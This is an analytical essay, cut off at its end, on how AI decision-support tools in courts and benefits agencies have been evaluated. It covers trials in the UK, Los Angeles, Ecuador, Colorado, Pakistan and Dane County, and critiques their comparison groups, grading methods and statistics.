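The Home Office also asked users whether the summaries had influenced their decisions. None of those interviewed thought so, but they couldn't have reported an omission they hadn't noticed. According to a legal opinion described by EIN, an immigration law information service, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" rather than just organising the original documents. Caseworkers had reason to be careful with the summaries, which didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. Among survey respondents, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries.

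The evaluation contains no appeal results. It appeared less than a year after the first pilot began, and British immigration appeals now take more than a year on average, so few appeals could have finished in time. The Home Office recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after any wider launch. Every asylum caseworker had access to the search tool by November 2025, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Alex Norris (2025).

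### Draft rulings in Los Angeles

Civil judges in Los Angeles began testing an AI tool called Learned Hand in 2026. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* reports that about six judges have access to the tool, which condenses legal filings and also drafts tentative rulings in the judge's own style. The pilot costs just over $300,000, or about $50,000 per judge, and should continue into early 2027.

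The court requires judges to review and edit each draft. Learned Hand's maker says the software also checks every sentence against the cited sources. This check can catch an invented case, but it can't detect when the draft leaves out a strong argument.

Critics worry more about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and a judge outside the pilot warned that a judge who starts with a draft may never form an independent view. Court officials reply that clerks and research attorneys have always drafted rulings for judges. Hochman thinks clerks' drafts sway judges too, so the comparison does not answer his objection.

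KFI's report mentions no measure of time or decision quality by which the court will judge the pilot. A tentative ruling is a provisional decision that a judge can change after hearing the lawyers, so the court could compare how often judges change these rulings with and without the tool. A lower rate would be ambiguous, because the drafts could be better or judges could have become attached to them. The pilot covers requests for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. Appeal courts reconsider these rulings afresh, so reversals would be fairly informative, but six judges are unlikely to produce enough finished appeals by early 2027.

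### Fifty cases in Ecuador

*Evaluating AI decision tools in Ecuador's courts*, by Rodríguez-Salcedo, Martínez-Bonilla and colleagues, makes the strongest published claims for AI assistance in a working court, but it is one of the smallest studies. It compares 25 cases decided before the courts adopted AI tools with 25 decided afterwards. The cases were selected by hand and matched by jurisdiction and type of procedure. The paper does not name the tools.

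Rodríguez-Salcedo and colleagues report that the average case took 72.4 days before AI and 48.9 days after it. Average agreement between evaluators, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.65 to 0.80, and legal citations in judgments rose from 15.3 to 18.7 per 1,000 words. They conclude that AI improved both efficiency and the quality of legal reasoning, though they call the findings exploratory.

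The evidence on quality does not support that conclusion. The agreement figures come from only five pairs of cases, and judges who use the same tool may agree because they repeat its errors. An AI tool can easily add citations to a judgment, whether or not they help the judge reach the right result. The study didn't track appeals or include independent expert assessments of the decisions.

The statistics on speed are also inconsistent. The article gives a t-value of 5.24, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 6.9. A t-value compares the difference between two averages with the variation expected by chance. The difference in speed would be statistically significant either way, but the discrepancy is a reason to treat the other figures with caution. A significant result also shows only that the two groups of cases differed by more than chance would explain, and researchers who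 choose cases by hand can create such a difference unintentionally.

### What before-and-after comparisons miss

Comparing an institution before and after it adopts a tool takes few resources and is often the only option once everyone has the tool, but other things usually change over the same period.

The mix of cases may change between the periods being compared. When Blasingame and colleagues matched immigration cases with similar earlier ones, the apparent effect of the quotas on merits decisions shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 2.2. Matching can account only for differences in recorded features.

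EOIR hired more than 300 permanent immigration judges in fiscal year 2026, so comparing that year with an earlier one would partly mean comparing different judges. Researchers can restrict the comparison to judges who served throughout, but judges who stay may differ from those who leave.

Institutions often adopt a tool when their backlog is unusually bad. Some of the improvement that follows might have happened anyway, as a temporary surge of cases passed or managers sent extra help. People may also work more carefully during a pilot because they know somebody is watching. In the Home Office's pilot, specialists screened every summary. If the department stopped that screening after a full launch, the pilot's results would no longer describe how the tool was used.

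A comparison group helps with these problems, but only if its members resemble the people who use the tool. Volunteers for a pilot may be faster, more comfortable with technology or more dissatisfied with the old system than their colleagues. Suppose volunteers went from 60 minutes per file before the tool to 50 with it, while colleagues without the tool went from 75 to 70 over the same period. The final figures differ by 20 minutes, but the volunteers improved by only 5 minutes more than their colleagues, so the tool probably saved about 5 minutes per file. The Home Office did not report how quickly its two groups had worked before the pilots, so readers can't correct its figures this way.

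Engel and Weinshall could make this correction because they had data from all six Israeli districts before and after the change. Their method still assumes that the districts would have followed similar trends without the new registrars. Random assignment, as in a recent trial with judges in Pakistan, avoids that assumption because only chance determines who gets the tool.

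## Trials in test settings: experts compare work done with and without AI

In a test setting, participants work on old or invented cases, so researchers can assign an AI tool at random without putting any litigant at risk. The work often has no known correct answer, so several recent trials have asked experts to judge its quality without telling them whether AI helped produce it.

### Blind paired comparison

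In a blind paired comparison, an expert judges which of two pieces of work on the same case is better, without knowing where either came from. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) used this method on the kind of questions students ask about contract law. Sixteen American law professors and two of Google's AI systems wrote short answers to the same questions. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers, never seeing their own. The researchers randomized which answer appeared on the left and made the formatting similar. When a pair contained one professor's answer and one AI answer, the judges preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time.

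The usual alternative is to score each piece of work, but some reviewers are more generous than others. Suppose one reviewer would give two drafts 6 and 7 out of 10, and a stricter colleague would give them 3 and 4. Both think the second draft is better. But if the generous reviewer scores only the first draft and the strict one only the second, the worse draft wins by 6 to 4. When every reviewer compares both drafts, differences in generosity don't affect which draft they prefer.

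Researchers who use rankings also don't have to define quality in advance. A scoring guide for questions sent to benefits claimants, for example, has to set how much thoroughness counts relative to clarity. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) instead asked reviewers which set of questions would be better to send to a real person. They cite a study by Robyn Tamblyn and others on research grant applications, which suggests that ranking can be more reliable than scoring when quality depends on values.

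A preference for one draft over another does not show why it is better or whether either is good enough. Reviewers may prefer the better of two bad drafts, or share a taste for long or polished writing. In the contract law experiment, longer answers won more often, although the AI answers still did better than their length, clarity and other measurable features predicted. The professors could also flag an answer as harmful to students, which gave a rough absolute standard. They flagged 12.1% of their colleagues' answers and 3.5% of the AI answers. However, the human answers were written quickly, because the instructions asked for about three minutes of writing and no research.

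To combine many pairs into one ranking, researchers often use a Bradley-Terry model. It gives each author a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B).

If an AI system has a strength of 3 and a professor has a strength of 1, the system should win 75% of their comparisons. If the system wins only 60% against another professor, her strength is 2, and she should beat the first professor two times in three, even if nobody has compared them directly. In the contract law experiment, this method ranked one AI system first, a professor second and the other AI system third. The model represents quality as a single number, so it fits poorly if reviewers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

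### The Colorado trial

When a worker in Colorado claims unemployment benefits, an examiner reads the worker's account of why the job ended and the employer's reply. If the accounts conflict or leave something out, the examiner sends follow-up questions. For example, a worker who quit may mention staffing and safety in passing, and the examiner has to find out whether those concerns meet the legal test. Poor questions can lead to another round of correspondence or a wrong decision.

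Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department and the US Department of Labor to build a tool for this task. One language model suggests topics, such as how the employer responded to a worker's concerns about COVID-19. The examiner selects topics or writes instructions, and a second model drafts questions that the examiner can edit, delete or add to.

Eight examiners tested the tool on 200 historical claims from workers who had quit their jobs. Each examiner handled ten claims a week. Each was randomly assigned to start with or without the tool, then alternated weekly. This design compares each examiner's own work with and without the tool. Examiners differ so much that comparing two separate groups of four might mostly have shown which group had the better examiners.

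Each claim went to four examiners, two with the tool and two without, and nobody received a claim they had originally handled. One examiner left early after a promotion, so the trial produced 788 drafts instead of 800.

Six reviewers from the department's quality assurance team and senior management then made 1,598 blind comparisons on a five-point scale, from a strong preference for one draft to a strong preference for the other. They saw the examiners' drafts, the questions the department had actually sent on each claim, and questions the model had written alone.

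| | With the tool | Without the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 4 seconds shorter | | 0.8 |
| Average number of questions, if the examiner asked any | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.002 |
| Share of claims with follow-up questions | 87% | 87% | |
| Reviewers' preference | No detectable difference | | 0.37 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. The results for time and quality therefore give no evidence of a benefit. They also don't prove that the tool had no effect, because a trial with eight examiners could easily miss a modest gain or loss in quality.

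Examiners said the tool helped them quickly confirm that an easy claim needed little work. They spent the time it saved on editing its drafts for complicated claims. They submitted the model's first draft unchanged only 22% of the time and almost never discarded it completely. Reviewers clearly preferred the edited drafts to those the model had written alone.

### User satisfaction

All eight examiners called the tool very or somewhat useful. Six said they would use it regularly and two said sometimes. Five rated its draft questions very good or excellent, and none rated them poor. An agency that relied on this survey would probably have adopted the tool.

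The examiners were less enthusiastic about specific benefits. Only half thought it saved time. One called it "a great timesaver", while another found it "pretty cool overall" but doubted it saved much time. Half also said it rarely helped them find topics they would otherwise have missed.

People can like a tool for reasons that have little to do with speed or quality. Before the trial, many examiners copied questions from their own banks and adapted the wording for each claim. A tool that removes this tedious step may make the job more pleasant, but an agency shouldn't count that benefit as an improvement in decisions. The examiners may also have been unusually receptive to the tool, because the department chose them partly for their interest.

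Users can also become more confident while their work gets worse. Magesh and colleagues cite an experiment in which software engineers with an AI assistant wrote code with more security flaws but were more confident that it had none. Surveys are better for finding out how people use a tool. The examiners' comments helped explain why the average drafting time barely changed, which the timing data alone could not explain.

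### Historical and concurrent comparison groups

The Colorado reviewers also compared new questions with those the department had originally sent on the same claims.

| Compared with the historical questions | New questions preferred | Historical questions preferred | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions by the model alone | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Questions by examiners without AI, during the trial | 56% | 26% | 105 |

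The first row shows that examiners with AI beat the historical questions, although the p-value of 0.1 misses the usual threshold of 0.05. Examiners without AI beat them by a slightly larger margin, with a p-value of 0.001, so something about the trial other than the model had improved their work. If the department had tested only AI-assisted examiners and compared them with its old files, it would have credited the tool with that improvement.

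A historical comparison group consists of work done before the trial, when conditions may have differed, while a concurrent group works without the tool during the trial, under the same conditions as the people who have it. The apparent benefit of AI in Colorado disappeared when the comparison used a concurrent group.

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the improvement. The eight examiners may have been more skilled than the average examiner who wrote the historical questions. They may have done better because they had no backlog and used a new screen that brought the relevant information together. Or they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect).

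If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool may help ordinary examiners more. If the improvement came from the new screen or the calmer conditions, the department could get it without AI by redesigning its software or reducing caseloads. A Hawthorne effect would probably fade after the trial. To test whether the participants were unusually skilled, the department could have reviewers compare the eight examiners' own earlier questions with their colleagues'. To test the effect of time pressure, it could repeat the trial with strict time limits for some claims.

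The model's advantage over the historical questions may also have come partly from clearer writing. Its developers trained it on questions by experienced examiners, after a larger model had corrected the grammar and made the questions more specific. The historical questions had not been edited this way.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced examiner under ideal conditions, and would therefore probably improve quality when caseloads are high. In their own study, however, reviewers who compared the two directly preferred the unaided examiners' questions to the model's, which is evidence against equal performance. The claim about high caseloads is plausible but untested. A rushed examiner may gain more from a decent first draft, but may also be less likely to correct it.

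A newer experiment shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment. In debt collection cases, Los Angeles court staff take about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to build an assistant that assesses whether a case meets each requirement and cites passages from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases with or without it.

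Most of the requirements are factual, such as whether the plaintiff sued within four years of the last payment, so the researchers could make an answer key. Three trained research assistants labelled each case independently, and the researchers used the majority label. The table shows how often reviewers rejected cases with a defect serious enough to rule out a default judgment.

| Reviewer | Seriously defective cases rejected |
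|---|---|
| The court, in a sample of its past cases | 0 of 6 |
| Students without AI | 8 of 11 |
| Students with AI | 9 of 11 |

Students who used the assistant caught most serious defects, while the court's past reviews caught none. Students without the assistant caught one fewer case, so most of the improvement over the court probably came from giving students up to ten minutes per case, a checklist that the court doesn't normally use and 80 minutes of training. The comparison with the court is rough because the court and the students reviewed different sets of cases.

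The students with AI still did better than those without it. Their average accuracy on each requirement was 5.3 percentage points higher, at about 94% compared with 88%, and their reviews took 26% less time. Much of the gain came from fewer wrongful rejections. For defects that a plaintiff could fix by amending the complaint, students without AI accepted 69% of the sound cases, and students with AI accepted 82%. Students sometimes followed the assistant when it was wrong, but they caught most of its mistakes.

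Defenders of historical comparisons can reply that old files, unlike work done by a concurrent group in a quiet room, show the service people really received. That is a good reason to test a tool under working conditions, but it does not justify comparing rushed work without AI to unhurried work with it.

A concurrent control group does not remove every difference between the groups, because participants usually know whether they have the tool. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that access to AI may itself make people more motivated. It recommends giving both groups the same interface except for the AI and judging their work by the same criteria.

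### Whether AI narrowed the gaps between examiners

Magesh and colleagues also suggest that the Colorado tool may make examiners more consistent. They divided the examiners by their answers to a survey question about how often the tool had helped them find new topics. Two had answered "often", and five had answered "sometimes" or "rarely".

The two who answered "often" asked 1.1 more questions on average when they had the tool, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts to their unaided ones. Reviewers rated this pair's unaided drafts below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with the tool. For the other five, the tool made no detectable difference to quality.

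This is weak evidence that AI narrows gaps in general. The comparison of the pair's drafts with and without AI has a p-value below 0.001, but it rests on 96 judgments of work by only two examiners. Those judgments can show that these two did better with the tool, but more judgments of their work would reveal little about how other examiners would respond.

The grouping is also a problem because the examiners answered the survey after using the tool. The two who said it often helped may have said so because they had noticed their drafts getting better, in which case the researchers partly selected them for having improved. Both findings also depend on the pair's unaided drafts. If those drafts happened to be poor, the two examiners would appear to improve with AI and to close the gap with their colleagues, even if the tool did nothing.

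Magesh and colleagues take the result as a sign that the tool may help less experienced examiners, which would be useful to an agency that has to hire many people quickly. However, they grouped the examiners by their opinion of the tool, not by experience. A better test would recruit both new and experienced examiners and set the groups before the trial began.

Reviewers could check consistency more directly with the existing data. Each claim had two drafts written with the tool and two without, so reviewers could judge whether the two assisted drafts had more topics in common than the two unassisted ones. Greater similarity would not show that the questions were better.

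### Questions and decisions

The Colorado trial measured the quality of questions, not decisions. Nobody sent the new questions to claimants or employers, so there were no new answers to use in deciding a claim. The extra half a question per draft could spare a claimant another round of correspondence or only give them more to fill in. Magesh and colleagues recommend that future studies record the number of rounds, the time to a decision and the appeal rate.

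The reviewers' preference is still a reasonable early measure, since an examiner who never asks about a decisive fact may decide wrongly. But some faults in the questions would not affect the decision. For example, if the employer's form already shows that a worker was dismissed for lack of work, clumsy questions will probably lead to the same decision as good ones.

The tool was LLaMA-3 8B, a small model from 2024 that Meta publishes for anyone to download. The department required claimants' data to stay on its own systems, so the researchers chose a model they could run there and trained it further on 46,000 examples. It was far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the trial is a poor guide to how much a current model would help. The trial's lesson about historical comparisons does not depend on the model, because the examiners without AI also outperformed the old files.

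### Highlighting and summaries of legal complaints

The form of AI assistance can matter as much as whether AI is used at all. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard discussion paper, tested two forms on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. Students were randomly assigned to see a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of the text, both or neither.

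Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average. Those with highlighting alone took under 16 minutes, or 30% less. The summary alone made no detectable difference. Highlighting with a summary saved less time than highlighting alone, but the difference between those two groups was not statistically significant.

Nielsen and colleagues found no loss of quality, but they measured it mainly by counting students' correct answers to factual questions, such as the state in which a company had an address. They did not ask experts to compare the students' work. Average accuracy ranged from 85.4% to 87.7% across the four groups. A formal test found the highest and lowest groups equivalent, but it allowed a gap of up to half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points here. A court might not accept seven more errors per hundred facts in exchange for faster reading.

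The researchers used indirect signs of effort to assess the quality of legal judgment. Students rated the strength of each case and explained their rating, and software measured the explanation's length, its reading level and how much of it repeated the complaint. The researchers also recorded whether students had scrolled to the end of the document. None of these measures differed detectably between the groups. But a student can scroll to the end and write a long, original explanation that misunderstands the law. Experts comparing the work blind would have been more likely to catch that.

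The researchers also used only complaints for which two attorneys had independently judged the AI summary ready to publish (58 of the 100 they considered), so the results do not show what happens when a summary is wrong. The results also come from early 2022, before ChatGPT, and a one-sentence summary is a very different aid from the detailed, linked summaries that courts can get now.

It is also unclear why highlighting worked. The software was trained to write summaries and highlighted the words that most influenced them. Yet students with highlighting were no more accurate on questions whose answers the software had marked. This uncertainty makes it hard to predict whether highlighting would help with other documents.

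### Trials that score legal work

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) randomly assigned law students to complete realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. Law professors graded the work without knowing which students had used the tool. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality improved, the least skilled students gained the most.

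Later systems did better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) compared law students using o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, with students using Vincent AI, a research tool that draws on legal sources, and a third group without AI. Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. o1-preview improved the depth of analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts or sources.

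*The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry, describes a trial in which law professors used detailed guides to score each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The researchers also planned to average the scores. Separate scores can reveal trade-offs that would stay hidden if reviewers only said which version they preferred. If AI raised clarity by two points and lowered accuracy by one, reviewers might prefer the AI-assisted version without anyone noticing that it was less accurate. The average would also hide the drop in accuracy, so an institution should look at accuracy separately.

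Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a still newer randomised trial, run by Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues with about 100 law students. Students who used AI to synthesise legal materials did that task 50% to 70% better than students without it. They also did better on a later analysis that everyone wrote without AI. At the end, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse.

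This fits with the GPT-4 trial, in which weaker students gained most, but luck in grading could explain part of the pattern. Memos with the highest first grades will tend to score lower the second time, and those with the lowest will tend to score higher, even if their quality has not changed. Because every student revised with AI, nobody can tell how much of the change came from the tool. Researchers could find out by having a random half of the students revise without AI, then asking blinded experts to compare each memo with its earlier version.

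## Randomised trials in working courts

Tests on old files and invented cases leave out much of what shapes real decisions, such as hearings, backlogs and the prospect of an appeal. To include those, researchers have to assign AI assistance at random to some working judges or live cases and withhold it from others. The largest such trial took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports how access to a chatbot called JudgeGPT affected 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts.

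### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts had about 1.9 million pending cases in 2024. The researchers built JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. When a judge enters a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword and gives the model the question and the ten best-matching excerpts. Footnotes in the answer let the judge open and check the excerpts.

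About half of Pakistan's trial judges volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive the tool with targeted training (1,197 judges, in three waves), the tool with general training (180) or general training only (182).

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Dates of course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, first wave | 487 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | March–April 2024 |
| Targeted training, second wave | 492 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | September–October 2024 |
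| Targeted training, third wave | 218 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | February–April 2025 |
| General training with the tool | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |
| General training only (control) | 182 | No | Technology and law | February–April 2025 |

Each course had six evening lectures. In the targeted course, judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers for invented citations. The general course covered subjects such as search tools and machine learning but did not teach JudgeGPT. The control group took the general course so that the effects of the tool could be separated from those of attending lectures or earning a certificate.

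Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the tool and the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50 prompts. This is the trial's clearest result, because it compares individual judges and relies on computer logs rather than the judges' memories.

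Some of the control group also used AI, however. In a survey after the course, 55% of the group's respondents said they used generative AI in their work at least once or twice a week. The control group had no JudgeGPT accounts but could still use ChatGPT.

The researchers also used a language model to classify the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT. On average, judges asked general legal questions in 40% of their conversations, asked the tool to improve text they had already written in 17%, and asked it to write something new in 15%. In about 8%, they asked how to decide a particular case. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked "what should be the fate of case?" Targeted training led judges to use the tool more for improving and summarising text and less for general legal questions, which the course had warned were especially likely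 to produce invented answers.

### More closed cases

Pakistan publishes the number of closed cases by district but not by judge, so the researchers could not compare the output of judges with and without the tool. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who had been in the first wave of targeted training. They then checked whether districts with a higher share closed more cases in 2024, relative to their own earlier years, than districts with a lower share.

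Their model can be written as

cases closed = district's usual level + national change that year + β × share of judges treated

where the last term applies only in 2024, and the full version also adjusts for the number of judges and vacancies. The estimate of β is 9,239. In the median district, 20% of judges had been in the first wave, so the model attributes 9,239 × 0.20 = 1,848 extra cases a year to the programme. That is 6.3% of the 29,201 cases that the average district closed.

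The records end in December 2024, which leaves only one year of data after treatment, and the control group did not start its course until February 2025. The estimate therefore compares districts where more judges had both the tool and a course with districts where fewer had either. It can't separate the effect of JudgeGPT from that of the lectures, the certificate or the attention, although the researchers designed the control group to do this.

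The share of treated judges was also only partly random, because judges decided whether to volunteer, and chance then helped to decide which volunteers entered the first wave. A district with many keen judges would tend to have a high share and might have closed more cases in 2024 anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant relationship between the share and the districts' earlier caseloads or staffing, which makes this less of a worry.

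But 2024 was an unusual year, in which the number of cases closed nationally rose by 50%, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, and the number of closed criminal cases rose by 82%. The model removes the part of this increase that all districts shared. If the increase was larger in districts with more treated judges for reasons unrelated to JudgeGPT, the model's estimate of JudgeGPT's effect would wrongly include the difference.

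The size of the effect is also hard to explain. The researchers calculate that each treated judge closed about 462 extra cases a year, an increase of a third. For the 487 judges in the first wave, this comes to roughly 225,000 cases. Yet the platform's records show only about 174,000 prompts from all users, including the second wave, between March and December 2024, or fewer than one for each extra case. A judge can reuse a template from a single prompt many times, but JudgeGPT's answers still seem unlikely to account for the whole increase. The course may have taught judges to work faster or to use other chatbots.

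The paper's summary table lists the share of treated judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, but a share can't exceed 1. The mistake may be only in the table. If those values went into the model, however, a few districts could dominate the result, and the figure of 1,848 cases would be wrong.

Other checks support the direction of the effect more than its size. The estimate stayed positive whichever single region the researchers left out. It was also positive when they used the logarithm of the number of treated judges instead of their share, though the version with the most controls was significant only at the 10% level.

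Mehmood and colleagues estimate that the judiciary could save about $38.50 for every dollar spent running JudgeGPT, because it could close the same number of cases with fewer judges. The estimate leaves out the cost of building the tool and training the judges, and it values every closed case equally, whether or not the judge decided it correctly.

### Appeals within the same courts

The trial's first measure of quality was the number of appeals per 1,000 closed cases, which averaged 19.35. The estimated fall in a district with median exposure was about 0.17, or less than 1%. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not close more cases by deciding them badly.

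This measure has the usual distortions of appeal rates, and it covers only appeals to other judges in the same district courts, not those to Pakistan's High Courts, the main appeal courts. The researchers don't yet know how many of the decisions a higher body will reverse, and they expect to wait several years to find out.

The measure is also of little use for criminal cases, because they are rarely appealed. The average district closed 12,097 civil cases a year and had 460 civil appeals (38 per 1,000), but it closed 16,717 criminal cases and had only 10 criminal appeals (0.6 per 1,000). The increase in closed cases was larger for criminal cases, where a drop in quality would hardly affect the number of appeals.

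A change in the mix of cases could hide a problem. If all 1,848 extra cases in this average district were criminal, its combined appeal rate would fall from 16.3 to 15.4 per 1,000, a drop of about 6%, with no change in the quality of any decision. An observed fall of less than 1% would then be slightly worrying, because it would suggest that appeals had risen among the other cases. The real mix is uncertain, but this illustration shows why the civil and criminal rates need separate analysis.

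### A language model grades the judgments

Since reversals take years, the researchers also examined the judgments themselves. Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial court judgments, so the judges supplied about 4,000 of their own through the courses. The researchers then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the course. As in the blind comparisons by human experts described earlier, the model was not told which was which. It was instructed to consider clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality.

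The model chose the later judgment in about 59% of pairs for judges who had used the tool after targeted training, compared with 42% for the control group. The analysis covers only 259 of the 1,559 judges, so the difference of 17 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 34 points. A stricter test in the same table does not rule out that access to the tool had no effect (p = 0.19).

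Other features of the text showed no clear change, but some of these estimates were also rough. Judgments in the control group cited about seven statutes and precedents on average. Judges with the tool and targeted training cited an estimated three fewer, with a margin of error of plus or minus six. The trial found no firm evidence of a serious loss of legal support, but it can't rule one out.

To check the grader, two Pakistani lawyers independently compared 90 of the pairs. Leaving out ties, the researchers measured how often two raters preferred the same judgment:

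| Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One lawyer and the other | 73.0% |
| The lawyers and the GPT grader | 70.6% |
| The GPT grader and Google's Gemini | 70.0% |

Raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so even the lawyers agreed with each other only moderately. The GPT grader agreed with the lawyers almost as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that its choices reflect some of what lawyers value in a judgment.

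But the agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader's disagreements with the lawyers favour one side. Suppose lawyers compare 100 pairs of judgments from judges who used the tool, and prefer the later judgment 50 times. The grader disagrees with them on 30 pairs, so its agreement rate is 70%. If it wrongly prefers the later judgment in 15 of those pairs and the earlier one in the other 15, it will also favour the later judgment 50 times. If the split is 20 to 10, it will favour the later judgment 60 times, which is close to the 59% in the trial, even though the lawyers in this example saw no improvement.

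Such a tilt is plausible because JudgeGPT may have helped to write the later judgments, and JudgeGPT and the grader both use OpenAI models. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries from those written by people and other models with some accuracy. Models trained to do this better also favoured their own work more strongly.

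Using a grader from another company may not avoid the problem. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found that models rated predictable text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. Gemini may therefore share GPT's bias towards smooth, conventional prose. Both papers tested older models on general text, so they do not show how strongly GPT-5-mini favours AI-assisted judgments.

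Any such bias is probably limited, because detection software classified 15% of the control group's text as AI-generated and the estimate for the group with targeted training was only about nine percentage points higher. The best check would be whether the lawyers themselves preferred the later judgments more often in the groups with the tool, but 90 pairs spread over three groups are too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

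A further weakness is that the judges chose which of their own judgments to supply. They may have chosen their best, and the course organisers' promise to invite the most engaged 1% to a symposium in Zurich may have encouraged this. A judge who had just learned to draft with AI might also have chosen a judgment that showed off the new skill. The comparison would then reflect carefully chosen examples, while most of the extra closed cases may have received much less attention.

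The grader also did not see the case files, so it could assess whether a judgment presented the facts clearly, but not whether the judge had ignored a witness or misread a contract. A well-written judgment could receive a high grade even if it awarded disputed land to the wrong person.

The trial therefore provides strong evidence that training leads judges to use an AI tool, and weaker evidence that courts with more trained judges close more cases. It found no sign of a large fall in quality, but its measures could easily have missed a moderate one. If the tool had caused one extra wrong result in every 50 criminal cases, the appeal rate and the grader probably would not have revealed it.

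### Bail decisions and selective labels

Bail decisions can be tested more directly, because a judge who releases someone is partly predicting what that person will do. If the person misses a court date or commits a crime, the prediction was wrong. Most decisions in the Pakistani trial had no such later event to check them against.

Researchers including James Greiner, Kosuke Imai and Eli Ben-Michael studied bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores that American courts use at this stage. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the PSA uses age and about eight facts about a person's criminal history to score the risks of missing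 court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge may ignore.

Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the researchers used those numbers to decide which cases the judge would see with the PSA. This made the choice essentially random. In every case, the judge also had information that the PSA did not use.

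Even in a randomised trial, researchers can check only some of the decisions. A person in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether jailing that person was necessary. This is called the selective-labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes researchers can observe. A judge who requires bail from everyone who seems at all risky may look very accurate, because the people jailed unnecessarily had no chance to show that they would have come to court.

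A judge may detain some people and release others with the same recorded history because of something the records leave out, such as a threat made in court. The detained people might therefore have behaved differently from the released people if they had also been released.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that randomising the advice avoids much of this problem. The following numbers are invented, and misconduct here means only missed court dates.

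| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, came to court | 600 | 620 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 150 | 130 |
| Cash bail, so conduct on a signature bond is unknown | 250 | 250 |

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is to release somebody who then misses court, and the table shows that the score reduces these mistakes from 150 to 130. The other is to require cash bail from somebody who would have come to court anyway, and the table doesn't show how often that happened.

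Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so about the same number of people in each would have come to court on a signature bond. Suppose that number is 750. The judge then required unnecessary bail from 750 − 600 = 150 people without the score and from 750 − 620 = 130 with it. If the number is 700 instead, the figures are 100 and 80, so the difference is still 20. The researchers can therefore tell that the score prevented 20 mistakes of each kind, or 40 in total, even though they don't know how many the judge made in either group.

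As a formula, with m for the share of all cases in which the judge released a person who missed court and c for the share in which the judge released a person who came,

change in error rate = (m with score − m without) − (c with score − c without).

In the example, this is −2 − 2 = −4 percentage points. An evaluator who considers unnecessary bail twice as bad as a missed court date can multiply the second bracket by two. The choice of weight is moral and political, but people who disagree about it can still use the same data.

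The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, a judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. The method also assumes that seeing scores in some cases does not change how the judge decides the others. A judge who reads hundreds of scores might learn to guess the rest, which would make decisions in the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect. The researchers analysed only first arrests during the study, partly to reduce this risk.

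### Dane County's results

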